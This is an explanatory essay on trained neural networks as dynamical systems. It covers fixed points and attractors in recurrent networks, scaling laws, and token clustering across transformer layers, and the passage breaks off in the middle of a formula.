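# Trained neural networks as dynamical systems, and the abilities that emerge with scale

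## Networks, training and dynamical systems: the basic ideas

A dynamical system is a state together with a rule that determines the next state. For example, a pendulum's state is its angle and speed, and the laws of motion determine what both will be a moment later. Artificial neural networks, the programs behind today's language models, fit this description in several ways. A network turns its input into an output through a series of steps, a language model writes by adding one piece of text after another, and training changes the network itself many thousands of times. The mathematics of dynamical systems therefore applies, at least in part, to trained language models.

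Other researchers study networks from the outside, by tracking how they improve with size and more training data. They have found that larger models have some abilities that small ones lack, often called emergent abilities. The two lines of work overlap in cases where a gradual change in a network's numbers produces a new kind of behaviour. A single neuron can illustrate this, but the example requires defining some terms first.

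### What a network is and how it learns

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, most of which are known as weights. The function works in layers. A layer takes in a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them and applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum. One common choice is tanh, whose graph is nearly a straight line close to zero and flattens out towards 1 and −1, so its output always stays between those values.

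Some networks pass each input through their layers once and keep nothing for the next, but a recurrent network keeps a list of numbers, its hidden state, from one input to the next. *A bio-inspired bistable recurrent cell allows for long-lasting memory* (Vecoven, Ernst and Drion, 2020) gives the standard form as h(t) = g(U x(t) + W h(t−1)), where h(t) is the new hidden state, x(t) is the current input, U and W are tables of weights, and g is a function such as tanh. Because each hidden state depends on the previous one, an input from many steps ago can still affect the current output.

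The standard architecture for large language models is a different design, the transformer (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2025). A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words such as "ing". Each token gets a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and every layer computes an update and adds it to that vector. At any depth, the vector is the sum of its starting value and all the updates so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this sum the residual stream. In symbols, x(l+1) = x(l) + f(x(l)), where x(l) is the vector entering layer l and f is the update, computed with different weights in each layer.

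Part of each update comes from attention heads, which move information between tokens. For each token, a head computes weights over that token and the earlier ones, takes a weighted average of information from their vectors, and adds the result to the token's stream. In "Ana found the keys and put them away", a head could carry information from "keys" to "them". The rest of the update comes from a small ordinary network that handles each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which has about 50,000 tokens in OpenAI's early model GPT-2.

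A language model's weights start out random. Developers train the model by having it repeatedly predict the next token in a very large collection of text. Its loss on each token is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and training aims to make the average loss small. A model that spread its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens would have a loss of about 10.8, and one that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69.

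The method for lowering the loss is gradient descent. For every weight, the training program works out how much a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and then it moves all the weights a little way in the downhill direction:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

where θ stands for all the weights, ∇L for the list of slopes of the loss, and η for the size of the step. In practice each step uses a fresh batch of text, and most developers use refinements that rescale the slopes.

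Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained the *Pythia* models so that researchers could study the training process. The models give an idea of the quantities involved, though they are small by present standards. The smallest has 70 million parameters, 6 layers and a residual stream of 512 numbers per token. The largest has 12 billion parameters, 36 layers and 5,120 numbers per token. Each training step used about 2.1 million tokens, so each model was trained on about 300 billion tokens over 143,000 steps. The team saved 154 checkpoints of each model, which are copies of its weights at different points in training. Eleven of these come from the first 512 steps.

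A training run also depends on its random seed, the number that sets its random choices. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) repeated the training of five small Pythia-type models, the largest with 410 million parameters, to get ten seeds for each size. The seed determined the starting weights and how the program shuffled and packed the text. Average accuracy was similar across seeds, except in two of the fifty runs. But on two sets of science questions, the agreement between runs on individual answers settled at about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Models this small get many questions wrong, and there is no reason for wrong guesses to coincide, so larger models might well agree more.

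### A network with one neuron

The smallest possible recurrent network has one neuron, one weight w and no input:

x(t+1) = tanh(w x(t))

The state of this system is the single number x. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (Al Mubasher and Awad, 2026) defines a state as the variables that, together with the present input, determine what happens next without reference to the system's history, and x meets that definition. The right-hand side of the equation is the update rule.

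If w is 0.5 and x starts at 0.8, the next values are 0.38, 0.19, 0.09 and 0.05, roughly halving each time. Such a sequence of states is called a trajectory. The value 0 is a fixed point, a state that the update rule leaves unchanged, because tanh(0) = 0. It is also stable because nearby states move towards it. An attractor is a state, or a set of states, towards which nearby trajectories move. When w is between 0 and 1, the point 0 attracts every trajectory, so the effect of the neuron's starting value fades.

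A fixed point is stable if the slope of the update rule there is between −1 and 1. This is because a state a small distance d from the fixed point will, one step later, be about d times the size of the slope away from it. *Microscopic instability in recurrent neural networks* (2015) also applies this condition to the average activity of a whole network. The slope of tanh(w x) at 0 is w.

When w is 2, the slope at 0 is also 2, so small deviations double instead of shrinking. A trajectory that starts at 0.1 goes through 0.20, 0.38, 0.64, 0.85, 0.94 and 0.95, and settles at about 0.96. One that starts at −0.1 settles at about −0.96. Both new fixed points are stable because the slope there is only about 0.17. The point 0 is still a fixed point, but only a trajectory that starts at exactly 0 stays there.

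A neuron with two stable states can store one bit. Suppose the neuron starts at −0.96 and we add an input to the sum inside the tanh for a single step. An input of 3 moves the state to 0.80, and it then climbs to 0.96 and stays there. An input of 1 moves it only to −0.72, and it returns to −0.96. The neuron therefore keeps its value unless the disturbance is large. With w = 0.5, the same input of 3 moves the state from 0 to nearly 1, but ten steps later it has fallen below 0.001.

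The change happens as w passes 1. A bifurcation is a change in the number or stability of fixed points or cycles caused by a small change in a parameter. This one is a pitchfork bifurcation, in which a stable point loses its stability and a new stable point appears on either side of it. A smooth change in w has created the ability to store a bit, which was absent before. The number of stable states jumps from one to two, but the distance between them grows continuously from zero. The stable points lie at about ±0.17 when w = 1.01 and ±0.50 when w = 1.1, and they approach ±1 only as w increases further. A less precise instrument would therefore detect the stored bit only at a larger w.

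*On the Expressivity of Recurrent Neural Cascades with Identity* (2024) proves that, with a constant input v, tanh(w x + v) has exactly one fixed point when w is between 0 and 1, whatever v is. For larger w it has one, two or three, depending on v. A strong enough constant input leaves only one, which destroys the memory even when w is large.

With w = −2, the state of the same neuron ends up alternating between 0.96 and −0.96 forever, so the attractor is a cycle instead of a point. If random noise disturbs the neuron with w = 2 at every step, a rare large fluctuation will eventually flip the bit. Each stored value is then a metastable state, which lasts a very long time but not forever. The Lyapunov exponent is the average exponential rate at which two nearby trajectories separate. With w = 0.5, the distance between trajectories near 0 halves at each step, which gives an exponent of log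 0.5, or −0.69. A positive exponent means that small differences grow.

Stable states of this kind help networks that learn. Vecoven and colleagues built recurrent cells in which the feedback strength, the counterpart of w, could vary between 0 and 2. They trained networks of these cells to read a series of random numbers and then output the first one. With a series of 600 numbers, two standard recurrent designs had an average squared error of about 0.99, no better than guessing. The new cells had an error of 0.16 when each neuron fed back only on itself, and 0.0005 when neurons could also adjust one another's feedback. With only five numbers, all the designs did well. The task requires the kind of memory that two stable states supply, so the result demonstrates the mechanism more than it ranks the designs in general. In networks with hundreds of interacting neurons, researchers can't get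 the fixed points from a formula, so they search for them numerically.

### Three ways to iterate a language model

Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, distinguishes three iterations in a language model, each with its own notion of time, so the model's "next step" depends on which iteration is meant.

| Iteration | State | Update rule | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
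| Over layers | The residual-stream vectors of all the tokens | The next layer adds its update to each vector | The weights and the input text |
| Over generated tokens | The text so far | The model computes probabilities for the next token; the program picks one and appends it | The weights and the settings for picking tokens |
| Over training steps | The weights, plus any running averages that the training method keeps | Gradient descent on the next batch of text | The design of the network, the training objective and the data set |

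The three are nested, because the model has to run through all its layers both to generate one token and to compute the loss in each training step. They also change at very different speeds. The weights stay fixed during ordinary generation and change only slightly in each training step.

None of the three fits the idea of a dynamical system as neatly as the single neuron does. An attractor describes long-run behavior, but a forward pass ends after a limited number of layers, which Farid puts at usually between 6 and about 100. Each layer also has its own weights, so a vector that one layer leaves unchanged may move in the next. In generation, the text gets longer with every token and can never return to an earlier state, so a model stuck repeating a sentence is in a loop only if we look at just the recent tokens. In training, the batches are random and the step size usually follows a schedule.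 Al Mubasher and Awad use a stricter definition than Farid and class networks that pass an input through their layers once as static, because they carry no state over from one evaluation to the next. This difference is more about words than facts, but theorems about attractors still do not automatically apply to layers.

### What a scaling law covers

All of this concerns one network at a time. Scaling laws compare networks of different scale, meaning the number of parameters, the amount of training data and the computation spent on training. For a fixed amount of data, the usual formula is

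L(N) = E + A N^(−a)

where L is the loss on text held back from training, N is the number of parameters, and E, A and a are constants that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. The term A N^(−a) shrinks as the model grows. E is the floor under the loss. With unlimited data as well as unlimited size, *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) identifies that floor with the entropy of natural text, the unpredictability that remains because a sentence can go on in more than one way.

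Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, refitted the data from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla experiments and obtained E = 1.817, A = 477.8 and a = 0.3473, with a separate term for limited data. With unlimited data, that term vanishes and the formula gives a loss of 2.61 for a model with 100 million parameters, 2.17 for one billion and 1.98 for ten billion. Each tenfold increase in parameters removes a bit more than half of the remaining gap between the loss and its floor, E. Barkeshli and colleagues also found that leaving E out of the fit can reduce the estimate of the exponent a to less than half its proper value.

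These are fitted curves, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats them as local empirical models because the slope can differ between experimental regimes. In the Chinchilla data, the corresponding exponent for the amount of text ranged from about 0.3 to 0.6 depending on model size.

L is an average over all the tokens in the test text, so it can hide a large improvement on a few of them. Suppose that one token in 100,000 is the answer to a sum. If a model went from hopeless at sums to perfect, and its loss on those tokens fell from 3 to 0, its average loss would fall by only 0.00003, which nobody would notice on the curve. The shape of the curve also does not depend on the model learning anything like language. Barkeshli and colleagues found the same form of law in two-layer transformers that learned to predict random walks on a random network of points, a task with no grammar,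 facts or arithmetic. A scaling law can therefore forecast a larger model's average loss quite well without predicting what that model will be able to do.

Anyone who knows the single neuron's update rule, the weight w, the starting value and the inputs can work out what the neuron will do. The update rules of a language model are just as explicit, but they contain billions of weights. The model's scale is known and predicts its average loss. Its training objective fits on one line, but the PolyPythias runs shared an objective and gave different answers to many of the same questions. How well can we predict what a trained network will do from its update rules, scale or objective, separately or together?

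## Fixed points and attractors in trained recurrent networks

The single neuron stored a bit because it had two stable fixed points with an unstable one between them. A trained recurrent network can have a thousand neurons and a million weights, all set by training. To explain how such a network works, researchers first search for its fixed points by computer, usually with a method from *Opening the Black Box* (Sussillo and Barak, 2013).

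### How the search works

Write the network's update rule as h(t+1) = F(h(t)), where h lists the activity of every neuron and the input stays constant, usually at zero. Then define

q(h) = ½ |F(h) − h|²

This is half the squared distance that the state h moves in one step, so it is zero at a fixed point and positive everywhere else. (Sussillo and Barak used networks that change continuously in time. There F is the velocity of the state, and q is ½|F|².) The search then has four steps:

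1. Run the trained network on its task and record the states it passes through.
2. Choose several hundred of these states and minimise q from each one, changing the state and leaving the weights alone. One start is not enough because q usually has many minima.
3. Keep the fixed points, where q is zero to within numerical precision, and also the slow points, where q is merely small.
4. At each of these points, work out what happens to small displacements.

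Running the network forwards finds only stable fixed points, and running it backwards finds only those that repel in every direction. Minimising q can find both kinds, as well as saddles, which attract along some directions and repel along others. Slow points matter because few tasks require a permanent memory, and a state that barely moves during a trial works as well as one that never moves.

The fourth step uses the Jacobian J, a table of how strongly a small change in each neuron's present activity affects each neuron's next activity. For one neuron, J is the slope of the update rule. A small displacement d from a fixed point becomes approximately J d after one step and Jᵏ d after k steps. Along certain directions, the eigenvectors of J, multiplying by J scales the displacement by a single number λ, the eigenvalue, at every step.

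| Eigenvalue | What happens to a small displacement | What a network can use it for |
|---|---|---|
| Size well below 1 | It fades in a few steps | Restoring a stored value after a disturbance |
| Very close to 1 | It stays almost unchanged | Holding a running total or an angle |
| Size above 1 | It grows | Pushing the state towards one of two alternatives |
| A pair of complex numbers | It rotates as it grows or fades | Producing an oscillation |

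A fading displacement has a time constant of −1/ln|λ| steps, which is about 9 steps for λ = 0.9 and about 1,000 for λ = 0.999. Small changes in λ near 1 therefore greatly change how long memory lasts.

### Where the linear approximation holds

Replacing F by its Jacobian discards every nonlinear term in the update rule. Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021), in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, cite the Hartman–Grobman theorem to justify this approximation. The theorem applies to hyperbolic fixed points, where no eigenvalue of the Jacobian has magnitude 1. Close enough to such a point, the true trajectories are a continuous distortion of the linear ones, with the same number of attracting and repelling directions. The theorem does not give the size of the region where this holds.

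If an eigenvalue is exactly 1, stability depends on the terms that the linear approximation discards. The rules x − x³ and x + x³ both have slope 1 at zero, but nearby states move toward zero under the first and away from it under the second. This is a problem for analyzing networks that have to remember a continuous quantity, because they need eigenvalues near 1. Smith and colleagues write that the problem has not seemed to matter much in practice.

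Slow points need more care because the state drifts there even without a displacement. Sussillo and Barak therefore require the displacement to be large enough that its linear effect exceeds the drift, but small enough that this effect also exceeds the nonlinear terms. Errors in the linear approximation also build up over time. When Smith and colleagues ran the linear approximations of an ordinary network forward for many steps, the trajectory diverged from the network's real one, so they could test the standard method only one step at a time. They also point out that the search finds fixed points but doesn't identify which one governs a given state.

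### The three-bit memory

Sussillo and Barak's best-known example is a network of 1,000 neurons with three inputs and three outputs. Each input is zero most of the time and occasionally sends a brief pulse of +1 or −1. Each output must show the sign of the last pulse on its own input and ignore the other two inputs. The network must therefore be able to hold any of eight combinations, from (−1, −1, −1) to (1, 1, 1).

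Starting from 600 recorded states, the search found 26 fixed points. Eight are stable, one for each combination, and they sit roughly at the corners of a cube. Two have four unstable directions each and no obvious use. The other 16 are saddles with one unstable direction and 999 stable ones. A trajectory that starts close to one of these saddles runs to one of two stored combinations, depending on which side it starts. There are more saddles than the cube's 12 edges because some pairs of neighbouring corners have more than one saddle between them. Nobody designed this layout; it arose from training, which adjusted only the output weights, whose signals fed back into a randomly connected network.

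To test whether the network used the saddles, Sussillo and Barak studied the transition from (−1, −1, −1) to (1, −1, −1), increasing the size of the input pulse from 0 to 1 in small steps. Weak pulses displaced the state briefly before it fell back to the old corner. Larger pulses brought the trajectories closer to the saddle, until the state crossed over and settled at the new corner. A pulse therefore only has to carry the state across a boundary, after which the network's own dynamics take it to the new corner.

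That boundary separates two basins, each the set of all states that end up at a given attractor. In a Hopfield network, an older design that stores patterns as attractors, *Memorisation and forgetting in a learning Hopfield neural network* (2025) found that saddles with one unstable direction lie on the basin boundaries. But a saddle is a single point, and in a network of 1,000 neurons the boundary has 999 dimensions. *Finding separatrices of dynamical flows with Deep Koopman Eigenfunctions* (2025) therefore argues that fixed points alone are not enough to predict the effect of an arbitrary disturbance, and trains a second neural network to learn a function that equals zero exactly on the boundary.

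In another of Sussillo and Barak's examples, the network stored its memory in slow points. They trained 100 neurons to output the average of the last two input pulses, which requires storing two continuous values. Their search found a two-dimensional sheet of slow points with only two true fixed points on it, so a search for exact fixed points would have missed nearly all of the memory. The state drifted visibly across the sheet over 1,000 seconds, but a normal trial took only about 30 seconds.

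### Reading a review along a line

A line attractor is a line of fixed points, the one-dimensional version of such a sheet. If a disturbance pushes the state off the line, the state returns to it, but a push along the line moves the state to a new position, where it stays. The position can therefore hold a running total. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) found line attractors in networks that read real text (*Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*).

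In one study, researchers trained four kinds of recurrent network to label text as positive or negative. One was the basic design, and the other three (the LSTM, the GRU and the update-gate network) had gates. Gates are trained parts that control how much of the old state to keep. The data were 50,000 IMDB film reviews, 500,000 Yelp reviews and 11,855 sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. For each architecture, a search found about 500 approximate fixed points, spread along a curve aligned with the output weights. In the LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, the slowest direction had a time constant of around 1,000 tokens and the next two around 100. The average review has about 175 words, so only a few directions could carry information from its beginning to its end.

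The linear approximation gives the lasting effect of a single word:

shift ≈ r (ℓ · B x)

Here x is the word's vector and B is the Jacobian with respect to the input, so B x is the immediate change in the state. The left eigenvector ℓ picks out the part of that change that will last, and the right eigenvector r points along the line. Words such as "amazing" had a large value of ℓ · B x with one sign, "horrible" and similar words had the opposite sign, and neutral words were near zero. Because the eigenvalue is close to 1, a word moves the state by nearly the same amount wherever it appears in the review. These shifts add up, so the network mostly counts positive and negative words, and the final position determines the predicted sentiment.

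If that is right, a simple classifier that ignores word order should do about as well, and it did. On IMDB it scored 88.5%, slightly above all four networks. On Yelp it scored 93.4%, against 95 to 96% for the gated networks. Counting words does not explain this gap of about two points, and Maheswaranathan and colleagues suspect that the gated networks also handle phrases such as "not bad".

The linear description is more useful for explaining the LSTM than for replacing it. Its error was around 10% for a single step, but the errors accumulated, and the linearised LSTM classified reviews much worse than the original. A linear model trained from scratch came within about 3% of the LSTM, so the task hardly needs nonlinearity. The line attractor was not quite universal, because the basic network that classified Yelp reviews had an unstable oscillation.

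### Motifs shared between tasks

Each of these networks performed one task. In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* (2024), Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo trained single networks, typically with 128 or 256 neurons, on 15 tasks, with a separate "rule" input indicating the current one. In one task, the network receives a direction, holds it through a delay and then responds in the same direction. In another, it responds in the opposite direction. Other tasks involve comparing two stimuli or sorting directions into categories.

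Apart from noise, the inputs are constant within each period of a trial, so each period has its own set of fixed points. During the delay, the network's state sat on a ring of approximate fixed points, and its position on the ring stored the direction. When the signal to respond arrived, the ring rotated from directions in state space that don't affect the output into directions that do. Driscoll and colleagues call such a structure, together with the dynamics around it, a dynamical motif.

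They tested whether different tasks used the same motif by changing the input from one task's rule to another's in 20 steps and searching for fixed points at each step. The ring of fixed points moved smoothly between the two memory tasks, but for a pair of tasks with little in common, the relevant fixed point jumped at a bifurcation. They also silenced groups of neurons. Silencing the group that was active in delayed responses harmed only the tasks that included a delayed response.

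The learning experiment is perhaps the most persuasive. A network trained on other tasks, with all its weights then frozen, learned "remember and respond in the opposite direction" through changes to only the new rule input, one number per neuron. Earlier training on just two tasks, one that supplied the reversal and one that supplied the memory, worked about as well as training on all 14 others. Without a task that supplied the reversal, learning was slow and variable, and networks with no earlier training did worse still.

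The three tests support each other, but they have limits. A bifurcation along one straight path between two rules does not prove that the motifs are separate, since a different path might avoid it. The boundaries between groups of neurons depended on an arbitrary threshold. The tasks were built from a small set of shared parts, so it is not very surprising that the networks were too. But networks almost ten times larger, trained on two tasks without noise, still shared motifs, so limited capacity does not explain the sharing.

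The ring is also only approximately a ring of fixed points. In a network trained on the same kind of memory task, *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) found one stable and one unstable fixed point, with two slow trajectories that run from the unstable point to the stable one and form a loop. A loop like this survives small changes to the weights, which a true ring of fixed points generally would not. But most states on the loop are slow points, so a remembered direction slowly drifts towards the stable point.

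### The same tasks without stable fixed points

Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, showed that a recurrent network can remember information without using stable fixed points or lines and rings of slow points. They trained a network of 128 neurons in the ordinary way, then trained a second one on the same task with an added penalty, which was large if a linear formula could recover the first network's activity from the second's. The penalty left out the activity that directly sets the output, because both networks need it to produce the correct output.

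They did this for the three-bit memory, for remembering a direction, and for adding up one of two noisy signals. Ordinary training produced the familiar solutions at every seed and starting scale they tried, while the penalised networks used oscillations. In the direction task, the penalised networks had no ring, and the stored direction rotated with the network's activity during the delay. One penalised network for the three-bit task had no stable fixed point at any of the eight outputs. Another had an unstable fixed point at every corner of the cube. These networks still had fixed points but did not store their memories at them.

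The alternatives usually did slightly worse under training conditions, and the three-bit outputs had small visible flaws, so they may be poor solutions that would not arise in practice. However, some of them beat the ordinary networks when noise was high, and later work removed the flaws. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, started from ordinary three-bit networks with 64 neurons and moved the weights in directions that hardly changed the outputs, correcting small errors along the way. The eight fixed points disappeared while accuracy stayed above 0.999. Instead, the state kept moving within eight separate regions, mostly in directions that do not directly affect the output.

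Ordinary training reliably finds fixed points, even for some tasks that can be solved without them. Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, studied a linear network that has to reproduce a number after a delay. Keeping the weights small favours a solution in which activity persists along a single direction, and gradient descent from small starting weights leads to the same kind of solution. Keeping the total activity small instead favours a solution in which a faint signal passes through a chain of many directions and grows just in time for the output, but this solution is more sensitive to noise. The persistent memory therefore comes partly from the training method.

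This does not undermine Sussillo and Barak's account of their own network, because they varied the pulse and watched that network's state approach the saddle. Driscoll and colleagues' interventions provide similar evidence about their networks. But good performance alone is not enough to infer fixed points. If a network learned the three-bit task through ordinary training, a researcher has good reason to expect eight stable points but still has to check for them. The choice of analysis can also affect a network's fixed points. They changed when Smith and colleagues trained a three-bit network jointly with its own linear approximation, even if it started from the weights of an ordinary trained network.

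An attractor can be a set of states, not only a single fixed point, so eight regions that each hold the state could still be eight attractors. Minimising q would not find them, because the state inside them never slows down enough.

### Why the method does not carry over to transformers

The search for fixed points depends on applying the same update rule at every step, but each layer of a transformer has its own weights. The eigenvalues of the separate layers' Jacobians can also be misleading about whether a displacement grows or shrinks over several layers, because each layer multiplies it by a different Jacobian. Suppose one layer turns a displacement (a, b) into (2b, 0) and another turns it into (0, 2a). All the eigenvalues of both layers are zero, and applying either layer twice reduces any displacement to zero. Yet alternating them, starting with the second, multiplies a displacement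 along the first axis by four every two layers.

When each token counts as one step, a transformer applies the same update rule at every step, but its state grows with each token, so no state can be a fixed point. This obstacle is specific to standard attention, which looks back at stored vectors for all earlier tokens. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Transformers for Dynamical Systems* (2025) explains that linear attention, a simplified form, is exactly equivalent to a recurrent network with fixed-size memory.

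Looped language models remove the other obstacle by sending the residual stream through the same group of layers repeatedly. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) treats the state after 128 repetitions as an approximate fixed point and measures how far earlier states are from it. One model, Ouro, did not reach a fixed point, even though the change between successive repetitions shrank to a low level. Shrinking changes do not guarantee convergence. For example, a state that moves in one direction by steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on will travel any distance eventually, even though the steps shrink towards zero.

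## The layers of a transformer as steps in time

Researchers can treat a transformer's depth as time and follow a token's vector from layer to layer, even though the layers do not share one update rule. Much of the theory starts from the fact that the residual update resembles a step in a standard method for solving differential equations.

### The residual update as an Euler step

A differential equation dx/dt = f(x, t) gives the velocity of a state x at every moment t. Euler's method approximates the solution by computing the velocity, moving the state in a straight line at that velocity for a short time h, and repeating.

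x(t + h) = x(t) + h f(x(t), t)

With h = 1 and the layer number l in place of t, this is the residual update x(l+1) = x(l) + f_l(x(l)).

Euler's method follows the true solution only if the steps are small enough. For dx/dt = −0.5x, the exact solution falls to 0.61 of its starting value after one unit of time, while one Euler step gives 0.50 and two half-steps give 0.56. For dx/dt = −3x, the exact solution falls to 0.05 in the same time, but each Euler step of size 1 multiplies x by −2, so the computed values alternate in sign and grow without limit.

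The form of the residual update is weak evidence of a smooth flow, because we can write any rule F as x + (F(x) − x), however far F moves its input. The evidence is stronger only if each update is small and neighbouring layers act alike. Farid points out that whether a residual network approaches a differential equation as its depth grows depends on its starting weights and the scaling of its updates. Real models also have few layers, and training doesn't force neighbouring layers to resemble each other.

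In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) computed the Jacobian of every layer in three language models. A layer's Jacobian is I + R, where I represents the old vector passing through unchanged and R represents the effect of the update. If a layer were a fine Euler step, R would be small. In Llama 3.1 8B, a 32-layer model from Meta, the size of R relative to the whole Jacobian fell from 0.96 to 0.52 with depth, so it was never small. The overlap between the directions in which one layer mainly writes and those to which the next layer mainly responds was also about the same as for random directions.

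The vectors themselves change more gradually. In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) took 64 snapshots of the last token's vector in the same model, one before each attention step and one before each small network. For most of the 4,096 coordinates, the values in successive snapshots had a correlation above 0.8, even in the earliest layers. So the formula matches an Euler step exactly, but for a trained network the Euler reading is an analogy that fits the states better than the rules that update them.

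### Attention as particles on a sphere

Attention makes the tokens' vectors affect each other, so the moving object is a cloud of points. Rigollet (2026), in *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers*, reviews a mathematical model that keeps little besides this interaction. Every token is a vector x_i of length 1, a stand-in for the normalisation that transformers apply, so each token is a point on a sphere. It moves with velocity

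dx_i/dt = P_i( Σ_j w_ij x_j ), where w_ij = exp(β x_i·x_j) / Σ_k exp(β x_i·x_k)

Here x_i·x_j is the cosine of the angle between two tokens, and the attention weights w_ij add up to 1 for each token i. The constant β determines how much more weight similar tokens get, and with β = 0 all tokens get equal weight. P_i removes the part of the pull that would move the token off the sphere. Each token thus drifts towards a weighted average of all the tokens.

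The model leaves out a good deal:

| Feature | Simplified model | Trained language model |
|---|---|---|
| Rule at each depth | Always the same | Different weights in each layer |
| Tables of weights inside attention | Replaced by the identity | Learned |
| Small network after attention | None | One in every layer |
| Attention heads | One | Many |
| Tokens that a token attends to | All | Itself and earlier ones |
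| Depth | Unlimited, continuous | Up to about 100 separate steps |

Within these limits, for at least two tokens in three or more dimensions and any β ≥ 0, almost every starting arrangement ends with all the tokens at the same point. "Almost every" means that the exceptions have zero volume among all possible arrangements. The proof of this theorem uses an energy, proportional to the sum of exp(β x_i·x_j) over all pairs, that never falls as the tokens move, so every trajectory must settle at a stationary arrangement. Every stationary arrangement except the single cluster is a saddle, with at least one direction of escape, and the starting arrangements that lead to a saddle have zero volume. Rigollet adds that a recent proof covers two dimensions.

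The theorem doesn't give the speed of convergence. Tokens converge exponentially fast if they all start in one half of the sphere, as randomly placed tokens almost surely do when there are at least as many dimensions as tokens. But convergence can still be slow when β is large, because the rate constant can be tiny.

Where a model normalises also affects how quickly its tokens align. Rigollet compares two designs for tokens that all start at equal angles to each other. If the model normalises after attention, the gap between their cosine and 1 shrinks like e^(−2t). If it normalises before attention, as GPT and Llama models do, the gap shrinks only like 1/t². Tokens that collapse to the same vector can no longer carry different information, so the slower rate is one reason why normalising before attention makes better use of many layers.

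Long texts cause a different problem. Each token's attention weights add up to 1, so attention spreads thinly over many tokens unless β grows with their number n. Suppose that every pair of tokens has the same cosine ρ, and set β = γ log n. As n goes to infinity, a single attention layer makes all the tokens' outputs point in the same direction if γ is below 1/(1 − ρ), and leaves the angles between tokens unchanged if γ is above it. With ρ = 0.5, the threshold is γ = 2, and exactly there the cosine rises to 0.8. Some long-context systems, including Alibaba's Qwen models, scale attention with log n.

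### Clusters that last a long time

A single final cluster is of little relevance if reaching it takes a million layers. Two tokens are enough to show how slow the approach can be. If they are at an angle φ, each moves towards the other with speed w sin φ, where

w = 1 / (1 + exp(β(1 − cos φ)))

When the two tokens are at a right angle, w is 0.27 for β = 1 and 0.000045 for β = 10. The angle shrinks from 90 to 10 degrees in about 3 units of time for β = 1 and about 1,100 for β = 10. The tokens attract each other in both cases, but with a large β each token attends almost entirely to itself.

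Geshkovski, Koubbi and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic metastability in the self-attention model*, proved that the same thing happens with groups of tokens. Their theorem assumes that the tokens start in several small patches of the sphere and that the patches are far apart compared with their size. The tokens within each patch then draw together until they are exponentially close, and all of them stay near their own patch until at least the time

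(ε/n) exp((1 − α)β)

where n is the number of tokens, ε measures the size of the patches, and α is the largest cosine between tokens in different patches, with some margin. Since 1 − α is positive, this time grows exponentially with β. The clusters are metastable states, because the only arrangement that attracts nearby ones for good is the single cluster.

The starting condition is strict, especially for longer texts. For 1,000 tokens in patches centred at right angles, with ε = 0.01, β has to be above about 36. Many tokens placed at random on a circle rarely meet the condition, but simulations still show lasting clusters. In an example from Geshkovski and colleagues, with five tokens on a circle and β = 4, two groups formed by time 9 and lasted until about time 356. If one layer counts as one unit of time, every current language model would reach its last layer while both groups were still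 there.

For very large β, the slow phase ends in a sequence of sudden mergers. The closest pair of clusters merges first while the others hardly move, the energy jumps to a higher level, and a new plateau begins. Rigollet also cites calculations in which the number of clusters in the first plateau grows roughly as the square root of β, though these cover only special cases such as tokens spread evenly at the start.

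Other choices of weights lead to other outcomes. *Two-Clustering Regime of Token Dynamics in Causal Attention* (2026) describes a simulation in which 64 tokens in two dimensions passed through 5,000 identical blocks with random weights. Each block had four attention heads, and tokens could attend only to earlier ones. The tokens tended towards two clusters on opposite sides of the circle. In simulations that did not confine tokens to a sphere, *Dynamical Properties of Tokens in Self-Attention and Effects of Positional Encoding* (2025) found that tokens shrank to zero under some weights and diverged to infinity under others. The gathering of tokens in a few places thus seems a fairly general feature of attention, but whether they end in a single cluster depends on the assumptions.

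### Clustering in trained models

Tokens cluster in some trained models. Rigollet reproduces measurements from ALBERT, a language model that is unusually close to the theory because it uses the same weights in every layer. The cosine similarities between its tokens concentrate near 1 as depth increases. Plots in *Dynamical Properties of Tokens in Self-Attention and Effects of Positional Encoding* also show GPT-2's token trajectories forming clusters in the later layers.

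Farid compared GPT-2 with a copy that had random weights. For 20 prompts, he scaled each token's vector to length 1, averaged the vectors and took the length of the average. This measure of alignment is 1 if all the vectors point the same way and near 0 if they point in unrelated directions. With random weights, alignment rose from 0.19 to 0.80 over the twelve layers, much as the theory predicts. In the trained model, it started at 0.81 and stayed between 0.76 and 0.87.

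Training evidently changed something, but the comparison does not isolate what the layers do. The trained model's vectors are already aligned at the start, so their alignment has little room to rise. High alignment also does not necessarily mean that tokens have merged, because a large constant component shared by every vector would keep alignment high even if the tokens differed in other ways. A better test would give the trained and random networks the same starting vectors and subtract the component that the vectors share across all texts.

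### A map with two coordinates

Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, made a comparison of this kind. They ran 96 long documents (books, scientific papers and government reports) through each network and summarised the token vectors of each document, at each layer, with two numbers:

u = |δ|² / √(tr C²)  and  d_C = (tr C)² / tr C²

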